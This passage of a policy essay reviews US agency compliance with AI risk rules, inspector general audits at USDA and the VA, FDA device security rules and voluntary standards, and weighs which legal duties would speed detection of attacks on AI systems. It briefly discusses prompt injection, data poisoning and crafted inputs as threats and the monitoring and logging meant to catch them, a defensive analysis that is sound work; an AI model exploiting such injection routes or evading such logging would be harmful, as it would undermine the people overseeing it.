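For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) then filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from active use. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that it was still developing the monitoring and had not completed an independent review. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce,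 and Health and Human Services posted no update and did not respond.

Reclassification may be correct, since an office assistant isn't necessarily the main basis for any decision. But the agencies judge their own systems, and a completed form is weak evidence that anyone is looking for errors.

### What auditors found

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within but independently of their management, have checked two departments in more depth. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined the 82 AI uses that the Department of Agriculture had listed as operational. Seventy-three had started without the security authorisation the department requires, and two of the other nine lacked the necessary records. The auditors also asked for the department's assessments of eight uses that seemed likely to be high-impact, but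 the department had not carried out or documented these assessments as required. It had also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices.

The inspector general blamed a decision to put AI adoption ahead of security and governance. The department accepted all four recommendations and promised to finish the work by the end of 2026. Authorisation is partly paperwork, so a system without it isn't necessarily insecure, but nobody in management could have known whether the 73 systems were secure.

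The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff used two general chat tools to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care, although the VA had not classed either tool as high-impact. The department's completed forms would not reveal this problem. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines, but the department did class a dedicated note-writing tool with similar functions as high-impact. In one collection of prompts that staff had shared with each other, 79 of 135 were clinical.

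The VA had no way to label text written by AI and no specific way to report AI errors, so it could not readily investigate errors or find patterns in them. If an attacker had corrupted some of the summaries, staff would have struggled to identify which patients' notes to recheck. The tools could not search the web during the review, so prompt injections on web pages could not reach them, but the VA has since enabled web search in one of the tools. After an early warning from the inspector general, the VA began work on reporting AI-related events through its existing patient-safety system.

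Many systems are hard for outsiders to examine. GAO found that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses only in March 2026, although requirements for such inventories had been in development since 2020. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US tax agency had 126 active AI uses, 65 of them exempt from public reporting or too sensitive for it. Secrecy can be justified, because a published list of fraud detectors would help fraudsters, but it leaves the public dependent on auditors.

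Because these controls were missing, an attack on the systems could have gone unnoticed for a long time. Neither inspector general reported an attack, so their findings don't show how much harm the missing controls caused.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an unsafe medical device off the market. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. They must also provide updates and list the device's software components. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA names data poisoning and crafted inputs among the threats that makers of AI devices should consider, but guidance isn't binding.

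These duties fall on the maker and mostly concern flaws in the product. The 2023 law does not require hospitals to check the device's answers for signs of an attack. If someone alters a scan before it reaches the device, the maker may never hear about it.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

ETSI, a European standards body, has published a baseline for AI security called EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI built on a UK government code of practice from January 2025. That code requires organisations that run AI systems to log what the system and its users do ("shall"), but only recommends that they analyse the logs for breaches or unexpected behaviour ("should"). This matters for detection because an organisation could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs.

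NIST's guidance on securing AI is also voluntary. Besides its taxonomy of attacks, NIST released a draft in December 2025 that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It has also been developing sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead, because prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It advised developers to limit what a model can do and to log enough detail to notice an attack. Failed attempts to use a tool are worth watching, since they may come from an attacker who is still experimenting. The centre suggested that a language model may be the wrong choice for a job if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

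Lawmakers could require organisations to log failed tool use, which organisations can start doing now. Nobody knows how to build a system that completely resists prompt injection, so organisations could not comply with a rule that required it.

### Which duties would shorten an attack

| Duty | What it could shorten | How an organisation could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, under the AI Act and M-25-21 | Time to detection | Track average accuracy, which a small attack barely changes |
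| Human oversight, under both | Time to detection, if reviewers catch errors | Train reviewers without measuring what they miss |
| Appeals, under M-25-21 | Detection of wrong refusals | Wait for complaints, which wrongly approved claimants never make |
| Keeping logs, under the AI Act | Investigation and repair | Store logs without reading them |
| Suspending a risky system, under the AI Act | Time to containment | Avoid any finding that there is a risk |
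| Reporting incidents, under the AI Act | Containment at other organisations | Fail to discover the incident |
| Impact assessments, under M-25-21 | Little directly, though they can lead to better monitoring | File the document |

### Stricter duties and their cost

A stricter law could close some of these gaps by requiring an organisation to check a minimum share of its decisions, chosen at random, and to test its reviewers with planted cases. It could also make the reporting period start earlier, as US rules on breaches of health data do. Their 60-day limit runs from the day an organisation knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence.

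Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that without safeguards like those in M-25-21, some of the riskiest federal tools lack real oversight. Anex-Ries added that agencies had been working on similar rules since March 2024, so the deadline should not have surprised them.

Opponents of stricter duties can cite the European Union, which postponed its own requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because it expected that starting on time would significantly raise costs. Vought likewise told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. According to FedScoop, however, the VA's inspector general found that leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced their decisions on oversight, and feared that this had left the chat tools with too few safeguards.

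Researchers still struggle to make AI systems resist crafted inputs, or to measure that resistance, so the lack of standards is a good reason to wait before setting precise requirements for it. There is less reason to delay random audits, which need no new technology and would require only one extra clerk at the benefit office.

Stricter wording may achieve little without enforcement. The Department of Agriculture has required a security authorisation for every system since 2014, yet most of its AI systems were running without one. Penalties for late discovery could even discourage organisations from looking, because an audit that finds an old attack also produces evidence of how long they missed it. Regulators could reduce this problem by lowering fines for organisations that find attacks through their own checks and report them promptly.
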